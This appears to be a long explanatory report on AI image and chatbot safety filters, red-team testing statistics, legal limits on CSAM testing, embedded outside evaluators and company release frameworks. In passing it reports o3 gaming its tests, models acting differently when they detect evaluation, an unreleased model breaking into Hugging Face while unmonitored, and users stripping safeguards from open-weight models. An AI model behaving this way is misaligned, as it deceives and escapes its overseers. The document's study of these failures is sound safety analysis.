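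The results for single categories are even less reliable. OpenAI does not give the number of prompts in each, but the percentages for sexual content fit a set of 193. If so, the apparent fall from 2.07% with Images 2.0 to 0.52% with Sunburst would be a fall from four pictures to one. The percentages for extremism fit a set of just 39 prompts. Sunburst scored 0.00% there, but a system that failed 2% of the time would still have about a 45% chance of getting through 39 prompts without a failure.

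With Sunburst, 87.7% of the hateful prompts led to a harmless picture, while nearly nine in ten sexual prompts were blocked. The filters therefore seem to matter far more for preventing sexual images than for preventing hateful ones.

*A Safety Report*, an outside evaluation, gave Google's Nano Banana Pro a safe rate of 52% on the T2ISafety benchmark, against 40% for Seedream 4.5, from the Chinese company ByteDance. Both did badly on violent and disturbing content. The 52% is not comparable with OpenAI's 99%, because the benchmark uses its own definition of "safe", and Google may permit some pictures that fail it.

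Nano Banana Pro tends to soften a dangerous prompt and generate a milder image. Seedream relies on blocking, and when a request gets past the block, the image is often highly toxic. Softening may still reduce the harm when it only partly works.

None of these tests measures how many harmful pictures reach the public, because nobody outside the companies knows how often users ask for them. OpenAI reports 4 billion images a week. If one request in a thousand broke the rules and the filter stopped 99% of those, users would still receive 40,000 forbidden pictures a week.

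### What strictness costs

A filter that blocks everything will catch all prohibited content, so a safety figure needs to be reported with the share of acceptable requests that the system refuses. OpenAI reported both for GPT-4o's image generator in 2025. It had built an automated test from thousands of conversations in which red teamers tried to get around the safeguards.

| GPT-4o image generation | Unsafe output | Acceptable requests refused |
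|---|---|---|
| Prompt and output blocking | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| The same, plus refusals by the chat model | 2.9% | 14.4% |

Adding the chat model's refusals cut unsafe outputs by about a third and more than doubled the number of wrong refusals. Whether the extra layer is worthwhile depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose one request in 200 breaks the rules. In a million requests, the extra layer would stop 80 harmful outputs and wrongly refuse about 85,000 acceptable requests, or roughly a thousand for each harmful output stopped. This surely overstates the problem, because the acceptable requests in the test came from conversations with people trying to break the system and were probably closer to breaking the rules than ordinary requests are. But even a tenth as many wrong refusals would annoy a lot of people.

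Filters are more likely to wrongly block people whose work or study involves sensitive images. A nurse might need a diagram of a breast for a leaflet on breast examination. An art student may want a nude in the style of Titian, and a history teacher or news editor may need a picture of a rally with swastikas on the flags. These requests share most of their visible features with the ones a filter should stop, and the filter cannot check whether the user is really a nurse.

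Someone has to choose the score at which a classifier blocks a request. If the score is a reliable probability *p* that the request is harmful, the choice depends on how much worse it is to let a harmful request through than to refuse a harmless one. If it is *k* times as bad, blocking is the better choice when *p* × *k* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above 1/(1 + *k*). A company that considers one harmful picture as bad as 99 wrong refusals should block at a probability of 1%. If it considers the picture as bad as four wrong refusals, it should block at 20%.

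The formula explains why one product can reasonably use several thresholds. The threshold for minors should be very low because a sexual image of a child is much worse than a wrongly refused family portrait. Sora 2's stricter treatment of minors follows this logic. The formula also explains why engineers need to test on live traffic, since scores that are accurate on a prepared test set may be far off when harmful requests are much rarer. OpenAI (2026) evaluated its new CSAM image classifier offline and online, and checked its performance across demographic groups.

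Softening a request avoids an outright refusal, but it can hide that the user didn't get what they asked for. The nurse may receive a neat drawing of a woman in a jumper, with no explanation. A test would probably record the picture as safe and might not count it as a refusal.

OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 give no figure for wrongly refused requests. This omission matters because a company could improve every safety score in those cards just by blocking more. Some indirect evidence suggests that OpenAI did not do this with Images 2.5. Between Images 2.0 and Sunburst, the share of adversarial prompts that the filters blocked fell slightly, from 23.1% to 21.9%, while the share that led to a harmless picture rose. But those prompts were all attempts to get forbidden images, so the results provide little evidence about wrongly refused requests like the nurse's.

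### Filters on conversations

Chatbots use much the same layers, with classifiers on the user's messages and on the answers. An image generator finishes the picture before showing it, but a chatbot usually displays its answer as it writes, so an output filter must either check incomplete text or hold the text back and make the user wait.

A user may also reach a forbidden answer through a dozen questions that would each pass a filter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October report on two chat models, therefore has separate evaluations for jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) and for jailbreaks spread over several turns. A classifier that receives only the latest message is poorly suited to stopping the second kind.

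Romantic talk raises the same problem over a longer period. Affectionate messages that may each be harmless can, over some weeks, amount to a relationship between a chatbot and a 13-year-old. An operator may also let adults write a love scene with a chatbot but forbid the same scene to children, and then it cannot decide from the text alone whether to block it. The GPT-6 report includes a separate evaluation of answers to users under 18.

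An age limit works only if the system knows which users are children. The system may rely on a date of birth that the user typed in, a guess based on how the user writes, or an identity check. Suppose the age check identifies 90% of children, and a classifier blocks 99% of sexual replies to users identified as children. The other 10% of children get the adult rules, which allow these replies, so nearly 11% of the sexual replies that children would otherwise receive still reach them. The classifier protects only the children whom the age check identifies, so it can't catch the age check's misses the way a second layered filter could. Making the classifier perfect would reduce the 11% only to 10%. A stricter age check would reduce it further, but would also treat some adults as children or ask them for identity documents.

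### When the user runs the model

All these filters depend on the request passing through the operator's computers. A ChatGPT user sends a prompt to OpenAI and gets back only what OpenAI's software releases. The user can't remove the filters because they can reach the image model only through that software.

Somebody who downloads a model's weights becomes its operator, running it on their own computer in whatever program they choose. The developer can include a filter in the download, as Stable Diffusion's developers did with its first public version, but the filter is separate software that inspects each picture after the model makes it. The model works just as well without the filter, and many Stable Diffusion users turned it off.

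Developers can make the safeguards harder to remove by building them into the weights. They can leave sexual pictures out of the training data, or train the model to decline certain requests. Anyone with the weights can still undo either safeguard by training the model further. According to Thiel's audit, users further trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make explicit pictures. This takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch.

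When people run a downloaded model themselves, the developer also can't take action against their accounts or keep a record of blocked attempts. If OpenAI finds a gap in its filters, it can fix it for every ChatGPT user at once, but a downloaded model stays the same unless the user chooses to update it.

A company that hosts an open-weight model on its own servers can filter the model's prompts and outputs, and for its customers these filters work like OpenAI's. But a customer who dislikes the filters can download the same model and run it without them on their own computer.

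## Testing before release

The failure rates that developers publish for their filters come from test campaigns, and the reliability of those rates depends on the quality of the prompts and grading and on the time spent testing.

### A campaign from start to finish

Restyle, the imaginary tool for changing the clothes in a photograph, is a useful example again because its worst misuse is easy to foresee. The testers begin by listing who might abuse it, with whose photograph and for what purpose. One entry might be a man with holiday pictures of a former girlfriend, and another might be a blackmailer who has only a stranger's profile picture. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, a guide from an industry group, recommends starting with the offences and then considering which of the system's abilities would help somebody commit them. Testers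 won't write tests for misuses they haven't thought of, so it is worth paying a few people who have worked with victims to read the list.

The testers then turn the list into prompts. Combining ten kinds of misuse, five languages, four degrees of disguise and five photographs gives 1,000 tests. The photographs should show invented adults, or real adults who have agreed to take part. The testers also write a set of ordinary requests.

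A script can run all 1,000 prompts overnight and repeat them for every new version. Developers can also have a language model reword each attack that the tool blocked and try again. Automated testing is cheap, but it mostly explores variations on attacks that somebody has already imagined. Testers also have to allow for chance, because an image generator gives a different picture each time it runs the same prompt. If a prompt produces a forbidden picture one time in twenty, a tester would have to run it 59 times to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

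Expert red teamers are slower and more inventive. They may notice that the tool refused a request for an odd reason, guess the rule behind the refusal and find a way around it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes this kind of testing from "subject-matter expert probing", in which specialists judge how useful the model's answers would be. For GPT-5, the company gave specialists a version of the model that answers any request, and they scored how much its guidance on biological scenarios would help a novice. Some outside groups also tested models with and without their safeguards. The makers of Restyle could likewise run their prompts with the filters off to learn how much the tool's safety depends on the filters.

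Grading 1,000 pictures at a minute each would take one person about 17 hours, so a developer may have a model grade them first. Suppose 20 of the pictures are violations, and the grading model recognises 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of harmless pictures. It will flag 38 pictures, 18 violations and 20 false alarms, which makes the failure rate look almost twice as high as it is. People can correct that in under an hour by checking the 38. The two violations among the 962 pictures that passed are much harder to find. If someone checks 100 of those pictures at random, the chance of finding at least one of them is only about one in five.

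Engineers fix the problems testers find by tightening a filter, training the model further or removing an ability. Rerunning the same 1,000 prompts then mostly shows that the model now handles those prompts, and little about how it handles others. The testers should therefore keep some prompts hidden from the engineers and write new ones modelled on each attack that worked. They also need to rerun the ordinary requests, because the easiest fix is usually to make the model refuse more requests.

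Some failures will remain. The team should decide before the first test how many of each kind it would tolerate, since people who choose a limit after seeing the results are tempted to set it just above them. A neckline slightly lower than the policy allows is tolerable at some rate. A nude picture of a real person is far worse, and for CSAM the only limit most people would accept is zero, although no number of tests can prove that a model will never produce it.

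### What a clean result proves

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean result, with no failures in *n* independent tests, is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out any rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so the highest rate not ruled out is about 3/*n*. This is known as the rule of three.

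| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in 4.6 million images |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 138,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 13,800 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1,380 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 138 |

The last column uses the estimate that Grok produced 4.6 million images in 11 days. A system with that output could complete 1,000 tests without making a forbidden picture and still produce 13,800 of them in 11 days.

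The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of 0.3% would get through 1,000 tests without a failure only one time in twenty. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.3%. If the testers see one failure, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and if they see two, it rises to about 6.3/*n*.

Real testing often supports only a weaker bound than this. If the grader recognises only half the violations, the bound doubles to 0.6%, or 27,600 images. The bound also assumes that the tests are independent, and 1,000 prompts made from a grid are not. If they amount to 50 ideas in 20 wordings each, and all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the testers have in effect run 50 tests and the bound is 6%.

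Still, a modest number of tests is quite good at finding large faults. A system that produced violations 0.5% of the time, as in the earlier example based on Grok's output, would have less than a 1% chance of passing all 1,000 tests in a representative set. Statistical limits are therefore a poor excuse for missing a fault that large. Making the tests representative is harder than running enough of them.

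### Why users are different from testers

A representative test would use a random sample of the requests users will make, which nobody has before launch. Logs from an older product help, but they miss the new kinds of requests that a new feature attracts.

Most safety tests use adversarial prompts instead, so the 3/*n* bound applies only to requests like those. The harm to the public also depends on how many requests are abusive. If one request in 1,000 is abusive and 0.3% of those succeed, 4.6 million requests will yield about 14 forbidden pictures. If one in ten is abusive, they will yield 1,380. The developer can measure the failure rate before launch but has to guess the share of abusive requests, which can change within a day.

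Users also learn from one another. Suppose a certain wording gets past the filters half the time, and at launch one request in 100,000 uses it. That gives 23 failures in 4.6 million requests. If a popular post then explains the trick and one request in 200 uses it, the same number of requests gives 11,500 failures, even though the product has not changed since it passed its tests.

Chatbot testers face similar difficulties. Anthropic's alignment tests put a model in simulated, high-stakes situations over many turns, according to the company's description, quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. Anthropic chose these situations over ordinary use because they are more likely to bring out rare behaviour, so the tests are good for finding faults but nearly useless for estimating how often users will encounter those faults. A language model may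 also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive their developers, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of evaluation affected their behaviour.

### When a successful test is a crime

A red teamer who gets a model to generate a forbidden picture of a politician can save it and report the fault, but generating child sexual abuse material (CSAM) may be a crime, even in a test. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt, in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, also point out that creating the material does harm even if no one ever shares it.

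The First Amendment's protection of free speech covers some AI-generated CSAM, according to *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* by Stanford policy fellow Riana Pfefferkorn (2024). It does not cover other such material, including faked pornographic images of teenage girls. This distinction is not much use to testers, who cannot know before running a prompt whether the image will show an entirely invented child or one who resembles a real person.

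No federal law protects companies or researchers who test whether a model can make CSAM (Mithani, 2025, *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its possession law, but a tester there could still face federal charges. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that the most effective remedy would be a narrow federal safe harbour, a law that would let companies test for CSAM without fear of prosecution. The Department of Justice could instead announce that it will not prosecute such work, much as it did for good-faith security researchers in 2022. That would be quicker, but a later administration could withdraw the policy. Private agreements between the department and individual companies would not scale.

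One objection to a safe harbour is that offenders might pose as testers. Pfefferkorn would limit the protection to a company's employees and contractors, which seems a reasonable answer, though a determined offender could still get a job at such a company. The other objection is political, as some people in Congress regard any such law as a favour to large technology companies, which they would rather punish.

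Pfefferkorn wrote about the subject again in the New York Times in January 2026, after Grok had produced sexualised images of children. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes her argument that current law fails to distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, which deters companies from testing. This explains well why a developer would not try to generate CSAM, but not why it would fail to check whether a tool will undress adults, because consenting adults can supply the photographs.

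Developers therefore rely on proxies, which are lawful tests of related abilities. Thorn checks whether a model can depict a child and, separately, a nude adult. If it can do both, Thorn assumes it can combine them. This assumption is cautious, but almost any general image model can draw a child, so nearly every service that allows adult nudity gets the same result. The test therefore does little to distinguish well-protected products from poorly protected ones.

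Removing one of the two abilities does not reliably solve the problem either. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary results from a model whose developers had filtered out about 94% of the training images of a concept such as children. The model could still produce an image of a child wearing glasses.

Other proxies test the safeguards one at a time. The developer can run forbidden wording through the prompt filter with the image model disconnected, so that no picture results. It can check the age estimator on photographs of clothed children and the nudity filter on images of adults. All three safeguards may pass while the complete system still fails, because none of the tests includes an image that combines nudity with a child.

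Working through a partner that is legally allowed to handle the material is slow. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that when a Thorn model underperforms, the team has to wait for partners to explain what went wrong. Even Thorn does less red teaming than it would like because it is unsure which parts of the work are legally risky. Meta, Microsoft and others have promised to red-team for AI-generated CSAM under Thorn's principles, but few companies describe how they do it.

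### The UK's authorised testers

In November 2025, the British government introduced a testing scheme as an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The scheme would let ministers designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as authorised testers, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The legal defence for testers covers non-consensual intimate images and extreme pornography as well as CSAM, according to Hanson's (2025) *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*. A minister told the House of Lords that the authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland wanted the defence extended to them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

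The bill has since become law, according to *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*, a page by the law firm Wiggin. The Act lets the Secretary of State make regulations, and a UK government policy paper explains that these may provide defences for people the minister authorises. Until a minister has made regulations and authorised a particular organisation, its testers are in the same legal position as before.

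The Act also makes it an offence to adapt, possess or supply an image generator optimised for child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years. A UK government factsheet published in May, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes how ministers may let relevant organisations possess such generators for purposes such as testing. In August 2026, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still marked the offence for England and Wales as "prospective", meaning not yet in force.

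Once the scheme is running, it will permit testers to test models but will not require developers to test anything. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to do more.

### Outside testers and what they may publish

Developers also bring in outside testers, because a company's own testers are paid by the firm whose launch they might delay. On the terms that OpenAI published in November 2025, outside testers signed non-disclosure agreements and needed written approval before publishing. The sample contract treated the output of any unreleased model as confidential, so a tester who found a serious fault before launch could still need the company's consent to describe it. OpenAI offered to pay these testers, but the payment never depended on what they found, and some declined it.

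Government institutes do some of this work. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that the US and UK institutes, alongside private groups, had helped to test its o3 model before release. OpenAI described their findings in its system card "where possible and relevant", so it decided how much to include. Britain's AISI works on AI-generated CSAM as well as on weapons and hacking. The US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and listed cybersecurity, biological weapons and chemical weapons as the priorities.

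In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. These "embedded" evaluators can look at internal tools and records as well as a nearly finished model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, would have "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR may publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, but Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories and decides what belongs in them.

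The first results came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, which seems broader than a right to redact predefined categories. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

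In November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, sets out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff were due to start six weeks of work in early December, without payment and subject to OpenAI's approval of each person. Transluce may ask for more access during the work, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

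Apollo's six staff have four months. Their agreement with OpenAI, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), has an unusual rule that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

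| Embedded evaluator | Who publishes | What the company can keep out | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, with no company veto | Sensitive material in set categories, as judged by Anthropic | Risk assessments, including how AI speeds up research |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Apollo, in two reports | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Whether models try to subvert human control |
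| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the scoring) |

METR will also look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Goodfire will study what happens inside models and write mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

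Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics complained that this was far less. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Its first point is fair, since Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) had also noted the lack of standards for access and reporting.

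None of these embedded assignments is about sexual images. Transluce researches child safety elsewhere, but its OpenAI pilot covers alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. Anthropic's partnership with the consultancy Accenture includes testing safeguards, which could include those against image abuse, though the description doesn't mention it. The new access improves outside scrutiny of dangerous capabilities and misaligned models, but it does very little to prevent the release of a tool that can make fake nude images of classmates. Preventing that still depends mainly on the developer's own red team.

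### How long testers get

The time available before release limits how many rounds of testing a team can complete. If running the tests takes one day, grading the results takes two, and fixing the faults takes three, a team with one week can complete only one round, with a day left to check whether the fixes worked.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. Some testers of o3 had less than a week, while GPT-4 testers had about six months before its release in 2023. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Staff had also complained that testing was rushed for the launch of GPT-4o in 2024.

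METR supported part of this account on the record. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it had less time to test o3 and o4-mini than it had for the earlier o1, and expected that more effort would have drawn out higher performance. It also observed o3 gaming its tests. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety and told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

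The two sides are partly describing different things. Automation can cut a month of standard tests to one night, so fewer days need not mean fewer tests. It helps much less when an expert needs time to think of an attack outside the standard set. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates. If the testers could start on the early versions, they had more time with the model than the days between receiving the final version and launch. But they would still have had only those last days to find any fault that first appeared in the final version.

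The newer evidence is mixed. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo was seeking embedded work when it published this in September, so it has an interest in the claim, but METR has made a similar complaint. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that also drew on pre-release versions. Apollo now has four months inside OpenAI, much longer than the period testers of o3 described, but that time is for studying training and internal use and does not guarantee four months of testing before any particular launch.

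The same agreements could also delay public knowledge of problems. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. That is sensible when publication would teach people how to exploit the fault, but if the product is already on sale, its users keep using it without knowing about the problem.

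All of this evidence concerns language models and the companies that make them. It is a weak guide to how long developers test an image editor, where the change being tested may be a new button that a team can finish in an afternoon.

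## Who approves a release at the main AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have each published a framework for deciding whether test results are good enough to allow the release of their most capable systems, known as frontier models. These frameworks are the best public evidence of who can stop a release, though they cover only some of the harms a release can cause.

### OpenAI

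The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk before deploying it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release the model.

At OpenAI, staff submit one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. OpenAI explained when it updated the framework that the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews both reports, assesses the remaining risk and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Senior management can accept or reject this advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Peters reports in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that the committee gained the power to delay launches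 in 2024.

The people who study the evidence most closely can therefore only advise. The executives who decide are also responsible for the company's revenue, so the main check by anyone outside management is the board committee.

According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to satisfy Californian and European law, the company treats the abilities a model shows in one round of testing as a minimum, because users may later get more out of it. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because testers could not rule it out. The company also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. Recording those conditions gives staff grounds to reopen an old approval. In the Restyle example, the record would have noted that the approval assumed people were editing their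 own pictures.

OpenAI has promised to publish its findings with each frontier release, but readers can't necessarily tell from them whether management followed the advisory group's recommendation.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023. One reason was that an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Under any procedure based on thresholds, the company's own estimate of a model's abilities determines how closely anyone examines it, so a model whose abilities are underestimated may not get the scrutiny that would reveal the error.

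### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, assigns release decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. Internal experts draft a Risk Report, in which they describe the models' abilities and safeguards and present an argument about whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Other staff criticise the draft, and outside experts usually do too. The two officers then judge whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans for development and deployment can go ahead.

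They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that appoints some of its directors. The board and the Trust normally learn of the decision after the officers have made it, but both must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models are already dangerous. The extra approval makes sense because a company in a close race can nearly always make that argument.

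Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with every model. If it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis. It may redact the public version of a report but must disclose each redaction, and at least 200 employees receive the full text. An outside review is compulsory only if a report covers models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and its redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's (2026) change log.

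Anthropic employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. In February 2026, the company separated its own plans from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It reasoned that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That may be right, but the change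 leaves more to the judgement of the two officers because fewer fixed rules bind them.

### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other four companies' frameworks from 2025 give less detail about procedure. At Google, evaluators look for early signs that a model is approaching a dangerous level of ability. Staff then write a response plan, which internal councils review and approve. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework named several councils that could do this, including one for responsibility and safety. Google reports some of the results in its model cards.

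Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, also from February 2025, executive officers receive the results of tests done before and after safeguards were added, along with a recommendation and arguments that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The officers or their delegates make the final decision. Microsoft had earlier set up a Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI to review OpenAI's most capable models before release. The board gave Microsoft a say over OpenAI's models, although Microsoft also stood to gain from their launch.

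Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, reviewers assess the remaining risk, and a leadership team can approve the release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Meta committed to stop developing any model it rated "critical" risk and not to release any it rated "high" risk. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 relied more on numerical limits, such as how often a model may answer forbidden questions about weapons. xAI also planned to make individual "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers.

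| Company | Who decides | Main harms covered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Senior management, overseen by a board committee | Cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of control |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and the Trust | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research |
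| Google (2025) | Internal councils | Weapons; cyberattack; manipulation; automated AI research; misaligned AI |
| Microsoft (2025) | Executive officers or their delegates | Weapons; cyberattack; advanced autonomy |
| Meta (2025) | A leadership team | Cyberattack; chemical and biological weapons |
| xAI (2025) | Individual owners for particular risks | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattack; loss of control |

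### The harms the frameworks leave out

None of the six counts sexual imagery among its main risks. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which includes a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, helps explain why. A tool that undresses strangers in photos harms people one at a time, so it could have 10,000 victims without causing an incident near that size.

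The frameworks come closer to covering how chatbots behave, because some of them include manipulation. But by manipulation OpenAI means election interference and organised campaigns to sway public opinion, which have little to do with a chatbot that encourages a lonely teenager to depend on it. The company calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, and thinks that monitoring after release often suits this risk better than testing the model beforehand. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer considered mass manipulation a critical risk under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI included it again in the companion document, which it wrote to comply with the law.

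Companies handle these other harms elsewhere. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described "platform safety teams" that write its usage policies, monitor the live product, take action against users and pass what they learn to the teams working on models. Its system cards for ChatGPT Images also report how often sexual prompts got past the filters. After an April 2025 update made ChatGPT over-agreeable, the company promised to treat problems with a model's personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch. OpenAI tests for these harms and publishes some results, but it has described who approves an image tool less clearly than who approves a model that might help someone build a weapon.

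Anthropic says its scaling policy covers catastrophic risks, while a separate Usage Policy and research on social impacts deal with other concerns. The company says it wants to keep the scaling policy focused on the measures that matter most for the catastrophic risks it prioritizes.

There is a decent case for this. Whether a model can help design a virus depends mostly on the model itself, so it makes sense to examine the model once, in depth, before anyone builds products with it. The risk that someone will use an image tool to humiliate another person depends much more on the product, including whose photographs it accepts and who sees the results. A framework that tried to cover every harm might cover them all poorly, and virologists and security experts are not the obvious people to review an image-editing feature.

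But this is an argument for having two procedures, and the public can see only one of them in any detail. Restyle would not trigger the thresholds in any of the six frameworks, since changing someone's clothes in a photograph requires no dangerous scientific knowledge, and neither would the "Edit Image" button on X. A company could follow its framework fully and launch either product without having to get approval from anyone outside the product team.

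### Two releases held back

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that the risk from AI depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back "when something looks wrong". He gave a recent example from Anthropic, which had paused the general release of new frontier models, and pushed back some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company had found that these were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

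In the essay, Amodei also announced a six-week delay that is separate from this pause. Johnson describes it as a delay to a model's release, but Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it applied to pretraining, the first main stage of building a model. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and no security incident had prompted the delay. The pause on releases had a narrower cause, and the passage Johnson quotes gives no fixed end date for it.

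The pause is good evidence that a company can finish a model, test the filters around it, dislike the results and wait. It is weaker evidence that the formal procedure works, because Anthropic clarified in April that it could pause whenever it thought appropriate, whether or not its policy required it to. A voluntary pause depends on the people in charge, who can end it just as freely. The quoted passage also doesn't include an error rate that the classifiers must reach, so outsiders will find it hard to judge whether Anthropic ended the pause too early.

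Investors did not seem to mind. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the essay, when AI safety advocates were increasingly criticizing the company. One day's share price doesn't prove much, particularly as Anthropic had been publicly traded for less than two weeks. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

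OpenAI's written thresholds played a clearer part in its delay of Astra. In August, OpenAI paused some internal work on the unreleased model and put off its wider release because of its hacking abilities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). OpenAI then had only preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. After more tests, it concluded that Astra did, and on 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that this was the first model it had placed at that level. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

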